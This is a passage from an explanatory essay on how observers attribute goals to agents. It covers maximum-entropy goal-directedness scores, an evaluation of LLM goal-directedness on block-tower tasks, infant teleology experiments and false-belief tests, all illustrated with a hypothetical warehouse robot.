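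An observer who sees Red drive west might conclude that it thinks the chute failed. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves that she can always update her attributions in this way. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update treats the system as having learned both what its sensors detected and that it has not yet succeeded. The paper calls this value-laden filtering, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating uses the sensor readings alone. The observer can recover ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing a different starting environment, in which success can occur only once. She would then say that Red thinks the chute probably worked but no longer cares about that case, which also fits everything Red does.

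### Scoring a stated goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a proposed goal and measures how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. The proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

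A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it, so they don't assume that it always succeeds. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of skill. For a single choice these policies have the form

P(*a*) = e^(β × EU(*a*)) / Σ e^(β × EU(*a′*)), summed over the available actions *a′*,

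where EU is expected utility given where the cheese is and β says how reliably the mouse picks the better action. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. In the corridor, picking a β simply means predicting that the mouse goes to the cheese with some probability *q*.

They score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, and keep the best one. Then they subtract the score of a pure guess, which for two options is ln ½. If the mouse really goes to the cheese with probability *p*, its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

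MEG = max over *q* of [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)] + ln 2.

The best *q* is *p* itself. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time therefore scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The score is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. Overconfidence would lower the observer's score a lot. If she predicted cheese with probability 0.99, the one miss in ten would reduce the score to 0.22, and if she predicted it with certainty, a single miss would make the score minus infinity.

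| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 10% of the time | 0.37 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time, so supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour. In the last line, a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes this consequence can make the scores for worse-than-random performance negative.

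For a longer task, the score is the sum of the terms for all the decisions, and its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each one. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9. Scores therefore accumulate like evidence. If our 90% mouse runs the corridor twenty times, the expected total is about 7.4 nats, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1,600 to 1 for a cheese-seeking policy over a random one. Because longer tasks allow higher scores, scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

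An observer who doesn't know what the system's goal might be can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal region in one corner without being blown over a cliff. They made the region one to four squares long and computed an optimal policy for each length. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because success is weaker evidence of trying when the goal is easier. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

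A theorem in the same paper points to a similar ambiguity between ends and means. If the agent's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome, provided the observer allows any utility function over each. Suppose Red's driving can change its battery level only by changing whether it is at the dock. Then Red scores at least as high for being at the dock as for being charged, so the observer cannot conclude from the score that Red goes there to charge.

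The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. With enough freedom in the utility function, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so the mouse that always goes left is perfectly directed at going left. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* allows this trivial attribution for every deterministic system. MacDermott and colleagues block it by scoring goals over states of the world and leaving out the agent's actions. They warn that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

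### Willingness and capability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese badly and still score low. MEG allows for agents of every skill level, but the score itself falls as performance falls, whatever the reason. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two causes. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

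GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, even if that was not very well, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

They tested this with simulated wooden blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out what the model is capable of, the experimenters record its errors in a separate task where it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate thousands of towers built by a hypothetical agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

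With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit it to an average of 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is its improvement over random picking divided by the improvement possible with those errors, which is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. Measuring errors don't explain the shortfall from 1, because the 16.8 cm figure already accounts for them.

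Three further tasks use the same method. In the first, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, which requires considering many arrangements. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia interrupt it. The third adds noisy measurement.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was within the margin of error. All the models measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5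 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

The more capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build, so their goal-directedness scores on that task were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it, although no model did the task perfectly. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take to suggest that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but the model still performed well below its capability.

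"Willingness" may be too strong a word for these results. A model that measures well in isolation could measure badly in a longer task because long inputs confuse it. The experimenters checked this with the Gemini models by leading them through the steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models mostly did better this way than when they worked unguided, so confusion is not the whole explanation. But developers may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim. The score shows how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but not whether any shortfall comes from a lack of effort or from another goal.

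The models are also old, and the experimenters had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same worry that failure may reflect a lack of ability. The study first tested a language-model agent's capabilities, then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks with more than one goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard and with goals that were only steps towards others. Its behaviour changed with the difficulty of the task, and also in response to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. An agent with only the assigned goal would have no reason to respond to those cues, so this agent is hard to sum up in one utility function. The study also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activations, which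 a purely behavioural measure ignores.

### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these measures captures an objective property. Some of their objections concern two mice chasing the same cheese, or attempts to infer goals from a network's weights, but others apply even to a single mouse.

In a maze without cheese, no route is better than another for getting cheese, so every route is optimal and a mouse that wanders at random looks just like one that is searching. If "directed at cheese" means "well predicted by the hypothesis that it is optimising for cheese", then the wandering mouse is directed at cheese. By the same definition, any agent is directed at anything it can't influence.

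This objection applies to the verbal definition but not to the formula. MacDermott and colleagues subtract the score of a random guess, and they prove that the result is 0 whenever the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that 0 is then also the highest available score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. They are right that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, since a hungry mouse that systematically searches an empty maze is looking for cheese by any ordinary standard. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Testing the same mouse in a maze with cheese could provide the missing evidence.

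Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices do affect its path, so it is unclear whether the theorem about lack of influence still applies. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the definition gives a score of 0, because every policy has the same expected utility and the most random policy that achieves it is to toss a coin. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, a mouse that takes the direct route can score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly conclude that the answer depends on the observer's "underlying ontology", meaning what she chooses to treat as an outcome.

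They suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues might in theory handle such cases, because it takes the agent's limits into account. But when the best an agent can do is no better than chance, the numerator and denominator of GD are both zero, so the score is undefined.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? More generally, if a goal is a state of the world described by a list of conditions, adding a condition gives a narrower goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. The cliff experiment supports them, since the narrower goal fitted the agent better than the reward it was optimal for.

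An experimenter can distinguish between any two goals by setting up a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If a mouse approaches a piece of cheese, for example, she can swap it for another piece or offer some other food. If the mouse treats both pieces of cheese alike, the goal of getting that particular piece predicts its behaviour less well than the goal of getting any piece. But she can always think of a finer distinction that she hasn't tested, so she can never list every candidate goal.

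Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores a policy for a stated utility function, or a stated class of them, over stated variables in a stated environment. Two observers who disagree about a score can therefore find the assumption on which they differ, and once they agree on it, they get the same number. This is consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim, that a score describes the fit between a formal model and a system. But the score isn't arbitrary for that reason, just as a car's speed isn't arbitrary because we measure it relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't consider such measures misguided, and they ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

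### One action, two explanations

Writing down the candidate goals is not enough if the agent's beliefs are also unknown. Suppose that Red comes to a fork and takes the east lane. Two explanations fit:

- Red believes that the dock is to the east, and wants to reach it.
- Red believes that the dock is to the west, and wants to avoid it.

More exact numbers don't help to choose between the two explanations. Suppose that in the first, Red believes there is a 0.9 chance that the dock is to the east, and assigns utility 1 to reaching the dock and 0 to missing it. The east lane then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the west lane 0.1. Suppose that in the second, Red believes the chance is 0.1, and assigns utility 0 to reaching the dock and 1 to missing it. The east lane now leads away from the dock with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is still 0.9 and the west lane's is 0.1. Because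 the expected utilities match, the two explanations also predict the same rate of mistakes for an agent that sometimes takes the worse lane. Behaviour of this kind shows how the agent ranks its actions, but many pairs of belief and desire produce the same ranking.

Watching Red for longer may not rule out the second explanation. If Red arrives at the dock and plugs itself in, the observer can keep that explanation only by adding beliefs of the kind that Dennett rejects as absurd, but an absurd attribution can still fit the behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the observer already knows what the system would do after every possible sequence of inputs, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, many teleo-environments generally fit, some of them very different in character. The paper contrasts this with the classical theorems of decision theory, which start from an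 agent's known preferences and recover its utilities up to fairly simple transformations.

In practice, researchers choose between such explanations by fixing the agent's beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, usually takes the environment as given and assumes the agent knows it too. The balloon experiment fixes the agent's beliefs by giving it a correct map. Dennett's rule of attributing true beliefs by default also fixes them, so if the dock really is to the east, the rule selects the first explanation of Red's behaviour at the fork.

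The assumption is usually reasonable for a robot with working cameras, but the support for it comes from knowing about the cameras, not from observing which lane the robot chooses. When the assumption is wrong, the observer attributes the wrong goal. For example, when Red races to the switched-off dock, an observer who assumes that it knows the dock is off has to conclude that it wants something there other than electricity.

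## Teleological explanation: goals without beliefs and desires

At the fork, an observer could not tell whether Red wanted to reach the dock or avoid it, because she did not know where Red believed it was. To give a teleological explanation, she would leave out Red's beliefs and identify the goal that the turn serves, given where the dock actually is. If the dock is to the east, only the goal of reaching it explains why Red took the east lane.

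Researchers disagree about what makes an action a good way to do something. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely judge an action by its efficiency. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think that an action needs a good reason, and that nobody has a good reason to pursue a worthless goal, however efficiently they do it.

### Action, goal state and constraints

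The rationality-based teleology of Csibra and Gergely has three elements: an action, the goal state that follows it and the constraints of the physical situation. Efficiency links them, and for movement through space this comes down to comparing routes. A goal *G* explains a route *r* exactly when *r* leads to *G* and

length(*r*) ≤ length(*s*) for every open route *s* that leads to *G*.

Suppose the direct aisle to the shelf is 20 metres long, the way around the pallet is 26 metres, and a loop along the outer wall is 45 metres. While the pallet blocks the direct aisle, the 26-metre route is the shortest one open, so the goal of reaching the shelf explains Red's detour. Once the pallet is gone, the observer predicts that Red will take the direct aisle. If Red kept taking the detour, that goal would no longer explain its route, even if Red reached the shelf every time.

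Path length is only one possible measure of efficiency. Red might save power by taking a longer route over a smoother floor. The principle is more definite than Dennett's undefined "rational", but the observer still has to decide whether an efficient agent saves distance, power or something else.

Because one condition links the three elements, she can work out any one of them from the other two. She worked out the action from the pallet and the shelf. If she instead sees Red drive around the pallet and disappear behind a rack, she can infer that the detour is the shortest way to its destination, which rules out everything on the near side of the pallet. If she knows that Red is going to the shelf and sees it swerve where a rack hides the floor from her, she can infer that something is lying there. She can't work out two elements at once, because if she knows neither the destination nor the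 state of the floor, Red could be swerving around an obstacle or heading for a different goal.

### What infants expect of a jumping circle

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants expect this kind of efficiency. They repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Infants look less at an event as it becomes familiar, and longer when something violates their expectations. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two events. In one, the small circle made the same jump, though nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

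The infants looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path. If they had only memorised the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same result for 9-month-olds in a later study, and gives significance levels of p < 0.05 and p < 0.01 for the two studies. In a control condition, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never served any purpose. Infants who saw this version did not show the same pattern, although the test events were identical, so a general liking for jumps doesn't explain the result.

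Twelve-month-olds also make the other two inferences. In one animation that Csibra describes, a small ball slips through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a big ball goes around the barriers and follows it out of view. The infants never saw the big ball catch the small one. But when the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. They also looked longer if the small ball stopped and the big one went past it. In another animation, a screen hid the space that a ball jumped over. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there was nothing behind it (p < 0.01). An empty space was physically possible, so the infants must have expected an obstacle because the ball had jumped.

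The 1995 paper, as its title indicates, credited the infants with Dennett's intentional stance. By 1998, Csibra and Gergely described the same result as teleological, because an infant can relate the jump to the rectangle and the large circle without any idea of what the small circle thinks. They conceded that they could not rule out that the infants attributed mental states. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), by contrast, interpret two decades of infant research as evidence that humans are born with a system for inferring the mental states behind an action.

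The animations can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same jumps. Any beliefs the small circle has match the actual obstacle, and any desire it has is for the goal. Csibra and Gergely therefore looked to children with autism, who have specific trouble with tests that require them to attribute mental states. If teleological explanation were only shorthand for mentalistic explanation, these children should also have trouble attributing goals. Nobody had run the infant test with them in 1998, but by 2003 Csibra could cite two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children do.

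For someone watching a robot, the dispute about infants matters less than the fact that the predictions work without attributing mental states. They also work for things that don't look alive. Infants attribute goals more readily to things that start moving by themselves, but the 1999 paper *Goal attribution without agency cues* concludes that this reasoning is not limited to persons, animals or agents. Csibra reports that 9- and 12-month-olds attributed a goal even when the experimenters had removed every sign of self-propulsion and left only enough information to judge whether the action was efficient.

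### Rational analysis

Anderson's rational analysis, Datteri's example of rationality without mental states, also attributes goals but not desires to a system. An analyst could apply its four steps to Red as follows.

1. The goal. The analyst needs grounds for choosing it other than the behaviour itself. Anderson takes the goal of human memory to be access to information that a person needs from the past. Red's goal might be to start charging as soon as possible, since a flat battery moves no crates.
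2. The environment, as far as Red has access to it. Suppose the nearest dock is 2 minutes away and works on 95% of days. A second dock always works and is 10 minutes away, whether Red starts from where it is now or from the first dock. Red can't tell whether a dock works until it plugs in.
3. The computing limits. Here, Red can compare two plans.
4. The best behaviour. The analyst compares it with what Red does, and revises the model if they differ.

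If Red tries the nearest dock first, it will start charging after 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 minutes on average. Going straight to the second dock takes 10 minutes. The analyst therefore predicts that Red will try the nearest dock every day, including days when a technician has switched that dock off.

Csibra and Gergely's principle fails on that day, because a route to a dead dock is not an efficient way to charge under the actual constraints. Rational analysis can still explain the route, because its second step limits the model to what Red can detect, and because a policy can be the best one on average and still fail on a particular day. The analyst doesn't have to say that Red believes the dock works, but she has begun to describe the situation from Red's point of view. Some of Anderson's commentators objected that his third step also needs assumptions about internal mechanisms. Anderson replies,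 in effect, that most of the explanation comes from the environment. He claims only that the output is optimal, not that the system performs the analyst's calculation.

### Goals worth pursuing

Perner and Roessler published their reason-based teleology in 2010 and developed it in 2013. *The practical other* explains that the theory's central notion is a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action. When you go to the cafeteria for lunch, your reason combines a fact about value with a fact about means, neither of which is a thought in your head.

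Because reasons are facts, they are also public. Your hunger can give other people a reason to help you or at least to keep out of your way. This makes prediction harder, because people have reasons to do far more than they actually do. Perner and colleagues narrow down the likely actions by what they call competency, which covers a person's abilities, responsibilities and access to information. Access matters because nobody can act on a fact they have no access to. An observer can treat access as another fact about the world, for example that an event took place within someone's field of vision.

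The teleological account competes with two other accounts of how people understand each other. According to theory theory, we hold a rough scientific theory about minds, in which general laws link unobservable beliefs and desires to behaviour. According to simulation theory, we imagine ourselves in the other person's position, notice what we would decide, and attribute that decision to them.

| Account | What explains your walk to the cafeteria | Must the goal be worthwhile? |
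| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationality-based teleology | It is the most efficient way to food | No |
| Reason-based teleology | Eating would be good for you, and the cafeteria has food | Yes |
| Theory theory | You want food and believe the cafeteria has some, and people do what they believe will get them what they want | No |
| Simulation theory | When I imagine being as hungry as you are, I find myself intending to go | Yes, as seen from your position |

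Perner and colleagues object that theory theory explains your walk to the cafeteria in the same way as the behaviour of any inanimate object that follows a law. It leaves out whether going there makes sense, which they regard as the first thing people want to know about an intentional action. They also object that simulation requires too much imagination. Someone who walks through a dark park imagining a pursuer may well walk faster, but they know that they are imagining things. If we understood other people this way all day, we would notice ourselves doing it. Simulation also applies only to sentient beings, so it is of little use with a warehouse robot.

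Perner and colleagues acknowledge, when they score the rival theories, that these arguments rest largely on their own intuitions about everyday explanation. The infant studies also create a difficulty for them, because infants expect a small circle to take the shortest path to a large one, and it is hard to see what is good about the two touching. Perner and colleagues require only that a goal be good in some minimal sense, such as being attractive. But if touching the large circle counts as attractive merely because the small circle heads for it, the requirement excludes very little.

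### Maxi's chocolate

Pure teleology fails when an agent is mistaken, as with the closed cafeteria. In 1983 Perner and Heinz Wimmer devised the false-belief test, which became the standard way to find out whether children can predict what a mistaken person will do. *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, by the philosopher Pierre Jacob, describes the test. A puppet named Maxi and his mother put a bar of chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves. His mother uses some of the chocolate for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When Maxi comes back wanting some chocolate, an experimenter asks the child where he will look for it.

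The correct answer is the blue cupboard. Most children over about four say so, but most three-year-olds point to the green one. Pure teleology predicts the younger children's answer because it ignores Maxi's own view. Chocolate is worth having and it is in the green cupboard, so Maxi has good reason to go there. A pure teleologist in the warehouse would make the same mistake by expecting Red to go to a working dock when someone has switched off the nearest one.

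Younger children do better on false-belief tests when nobody asks them a question. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Perner found that most three-year-olds who point to the wrong place still look towards the right one in anticipation. Jacob counts over thirty studies reporting that children aged 6 to 36 months have some grasp of false beliefs, though several attempts to replicate such findings have failed. In one of the studies, 16-month-olds appeared to attribute a false belief to a toy crane. This could mean that infants over-attribute beliefs, as adults do, or that the tests don't measure belief attribution.

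Experiments on helping are no easier to interpret. In 2009 David Buttelmann and colleagues let 18-month-olds watch someone struggle to open an empty box. If her toy had been moved to another box while she was away, the toddlers usually opened the box with the toy. If she had seen the move, they helped her open the empty one. Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that the toddlers took account of what she believed. Priewasser, Perner and two colleagues replied that moving the toy behind her back looks like a trick and makes it obvious that she wants it back. They added a third box, which had never held the toy. When she had missed the move and tried to open this box, most children still went to the toy. Priewasser and colleagues argued that children who were tracking her belief would have realised that she couldn't be looking for the toy there and would have helped her with the third box.

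Jacob (2017), in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, disputes this. Children who knew the agent was wrong about where the toy was could decide that giving it to her was the most useful thing to do, whichever box she was tugging at. He also doubts that the rival explanation is teleological. The toy's real location gives the children a reason to open the box it is in, but it doesn't give a reason for what the agent is doing. Children who see a trick, or a "wrong" box, also seem to understand already that someone is mistaken. So the third box doesn't settle which kind of explanation the toddlers use.

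### Reasoning from what Maxi has seen

Both versions of teleology need a way to explain Maxi's behavior. Csibra and Gergely let the observer add fictional facts and place them in the agent's mind, so that the goal becomes a desire and the constraints become beliefs, which may be false. They compare this with the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square root of every real number. Most explanations don't need beliefs, just as most calculations don't need imaginary numbers. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) adds that the principle stays the same and only its inputs change.

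Attributing beliefs also gives the observer new ways to influence an agent. If she considers only facts and goals, she can change what Red does by moving a pallet or switching a dock back on. Once she thinks Red believes a dock works, she can also consider correcting its map.

Perner and Roessler's solution, teleology-in-perspective, keeps reasons at the centre. With Maxi, an observer proceeds in four steps.

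1. She keeps a record of the events that took place where Maxi could see or hear them. The record includes putting the chocolate in the blue cupboard, but not moving it.
2. She treats the record as a supposition that she knows to be false: suppose the chocolate were still in the blue cupboard.
3. She reasons about what to do under that supposition. Chocolate would still be worth having, and the blue cupboard would be the place to get it, so Maxi would have good reason to believe it was there and to go there.
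4. She predicts that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard.

The observer thinks about chocolate and cupboards, just as she would if she wanted some chocolate herself, but in a situation that differs from the real one. She doesn't have to imagine being Maxi, as she would in simulation, or rely on a law about what people do when they haven't seen something move. The same procedure can handle differences in values, and Perner and colleagues use it to explain children's behaviour in a competitive bead game.

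The second and third steps require counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would be the case if something had been different. Children who get a counterfactual question wrong should therefore make the same error on the matching question about a false belief. This prediction distinguishes the theory from its rivals.

### The sweets on the top shelf

Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner tested this prediction in 2017, using stories from earlier experiments on counterfactual reasoning. A mother puts sweets on the upper or the lower shelf. Her tall son can reach both shelves, and takes any sweets he finds to his room. Her small daughter can reach only the lower shelf, and takes any sweets she finds to her own room.

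In the easy story, the sweets are on the upper shelf and the girl comes. She can't reach them, so they stay there. When experimenters asked seven- and eight-year-olds where the sweets would be if the boy had come instead, almost all of them correctly said "boy's room". In the hard story, the sweets are again on the upper shelf, but the boy comes and takes them. When asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most of the children said "girl's room". The right answer is that they would still be on the shelf, because she can't reach them. Most children didn't answer correctly until they were about 14.

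Leahy and colleagues then turned each story into one about a mistake. In the easy story, the girl is wearing the boy's jacket and her mother takes her for the boy. In the hard one, the boy stoops and his mother takes him for the girl. The experimenters could then ask where the mother thinks the sweets are, and the answer should match the answer to the counterfactual question. According to *The practical other*, the children's answers did match. They answered the belief question correctly in the easy story and said "girl's room" in the hard one.

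Simulation theory makes a different prediction for the hard story. A child who took the mother's place would think, "I put the sweets on the top shelf, my daughter can't reach them, so they are still there." The child would need no counterfactual reasoning, because the mother isn't using any. Perner and colleagues also see no way for theory theory to explain the shared error without special amendments.

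However, the amendment might be small. A child could correctly attribute to the mother the belief that the girl came, but then work out the consequences carelessly, using the simple rule that sweets go to the room of whoever comes for them. The same carelessness would produce the same wrong answer to the counterfactual question. Moreover, children in the experiment had to say where the mother thinks the sweets are, not what she has good reason to do. The experiment supports a link between attributing false beliefs and counterfactual reasoning, but it doesn't test whether children think about reasons.

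### Is the repaired version still teleological?

In *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, Jacob argues that teleology-in-perspective matches Donald Davidson's 1963 theory of action. Davidson proposed that when we explain an action by the agent's reason, we name two mental states, a desire and a belief, that together cause the action. For example, Maxi goes to the blue cupboard because he wants chocolate and believes it is there, and this desire and belief cause him to go. If Jacob is right, Perner and Roessler have a distinctive account of three-year-olds, but their account of adults is a familiar mentalistic one.

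*The practical other*, published the year before, suggests a reply. Perner and colleagues accept that we have to mention beliefs when someone is mistaken, but they argue that we must already understand good reasons to understand how a belief explains an action. To see why Maxi's belief would send him to the blue cupboard, we have to see that he would have a good reason to go there if the belief were true. On this view, acting for a good reason is the basic case and acting on a mistake is a failed attempt at it, whereas a theory that begins with belief-desire pairs treats the two cases alike.

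Even with this reply, the two theories still differ over which kind of explanation depends on the other, but an observer of Red would hardly notice the difference. Whichever theory she holds, she has to find out what Red's map contains before she can predict that Red will go to a dead dock. So Jacob's comparison is right about what the two explanations mention, even if Perner and Roessler are right about how we come to understand them.

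Jacob also objects to pure teleology because he doubts that a fact can cause an action unless the agent represents it mentally. In his view, the chocolate's location may justify opening the green cupboard, but it can't by itself make Maxi open it. In 2010 Perner and Roessler had suggested that one fact causally explains another if the second would not have held without the first. Jacob answers that mathematical facts also depend on one another in this way but don't cause one another. Limiting the suggestion to facts that could have been otherwise would avoid this counterexample. With a robot, at least, we can trace the causal link. The pallet reflects light into Red's camera, the software plots a new route, and the wheels turn. An observer who explains the detour by the pallet leaves out the steps in between, but an engineer can describe them without deciding whether any of them is a belief.

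Jacob also points out that the experimenters asked children to predict what Maxi would do, not to explain it. An account of how children explain actions applies to their wrong predictions only if they predict and explain in the same way, and he thinks this still needs testing.

### Can Red have a reason?

In the solo case, Red does almost exactly what infants expected of the small circle. On Csibra and Gergely's version, this is enough for an observer to explain the detour by Red's goal of reaching the shelf. The observer makes no assumption about Red's software, and it doesn't matter to her whether the crate is worth delivering.

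But the efficiency condition may be too easy to meet. A ray of light passing from air into water bends at the surface, and the bent path is the quickest one between its two ends. If we measure efficiency by time, the ray's path meets the condition as well as Red's detour does. We don't need to say that the ray bent in order to arrive sooner, because the laws of optics predict its path just as well. To exclude light, an observer must also compare the goal-based description with other descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues do with their agents and devices.

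Reason-based teleology also requires that there be something good about having the crate on the shelf. Presumably there is, because a customer is waiting for it. If we assume that Red feels nothing and has no interests, nothing is good or bad for Red itself. But *The practical other*, which does not discuss machines, never requires that the good be the agent's own. Your hunger can give me a reason to fetch you lunch. Similarly, the customer's need could count in favour of Red's delivering the crate, which Red has the wheels and sensors to do. A pure teleologist can therefore explain the delivery by a good reason, even if nothing matters to Red.

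It is harder to claim that Red acts for that reason. Perner and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view of rationality as a capacity to "perceive reasons and to conform to them". Red conforms to the reason and detects facts about means, such as where the pallet is, but it may detect nothing about the value of the delivery. If the customer cancels the order and nobody updates the robot's task list, Red will deliver the crate even though the reason to do so has gone. A language-model agent that reads the customer's cancellation email and stops would respond to more of the relevant facts, though it might only be following an instruction to obey such emails.

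The two versions differ most clearly when a robot does something pointless efficiently. Suppose a software fault makes Red carry an empty crate back and forth between two shelves all night, always by the shortest open route. Under Csibra and Gergely's principle, the goal of each trip is to reach the far shelf. For Perner and Roessler, there is no good reason for any of the trips. An observer could still look for something that makes them seem worthwhile from Red's point of view. But if Red has no view about what is worthwhile, the observer must give up explaining the trips as intentional action and look for the fault.

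On the reason-based version, then, Red's goals depend on whether its deliveries do anyone any good, regardless of the purpose its designers or training gave it. The reason to deliver the crate also isn't specific to Red, because the customer's need would count just as much in favour of Blue delivering it.

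## Whose objective it is: designers, training, users and teams of agents

The people who run a warehouse usually infer Red's goal from why they bought it and what they told it to do that morning, rather than from the value of a delivery. Unlike the circles in the infant studies, a robot comes with records of where its goal might have come from, such as a specification, a training run and a list of instructions, but these don't always indicate the same goal.

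Suppose the manufacturer designed Red to bring goods to where people need them. In training, Red earned a reward each time it put a crate on any shelf. This morning a foreman told it to take crate 14 to the packing table, and Red and Blue together have until noon to empty the north end. Red picks up crate 14 at the north end and puts it on a shelf in the south.

| Source of the goal | Red's goal | Did Red reach it? |
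| --- | --- | --- |
| The designer's purpose | Goods are where people need them | No |
| The outcome that training selected for | A crate is on a shelf | Yes |
| The user's instruction | Crate 14 is on the packing table | No |
| The team's objective | The north end is empty by noon | In part |

Both versions of teleology explain an action by a goal that the action serves, so the foreman's instruction can't explain this trip. We can use the instruction only to judge that the trip went wrong.

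### Goals from training

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can give a machine a goal in its own right. He builds on a common view in the philosophy of biology, that the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is what earlier hearts did that led to there being hearts now. His argument has four steps:

1. When a feature persists because of its effects, through natural selection or through learning from feedback, its history sets a standard for it. It can work well or badly.
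2. A function is not yet a goal. A heart has a function, but it isn't an agent. Functions belong to parts and features, while goals belong to whole systems.
3. A whole system has a goal if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they led to later, and so because they helped it to earn more reward over a whole series of steps.
4. Reinforcement learning works like this, and supervised learning does not.

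Supervised learning trains a system on examples paired with the right answers. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned this way. It guessed a label for each image, received the correct one and adjusted itself. Its guess did not affect which image came next. AlexNet has the function of labelling images, but in Butlin's view it is not trying to bring anything about.

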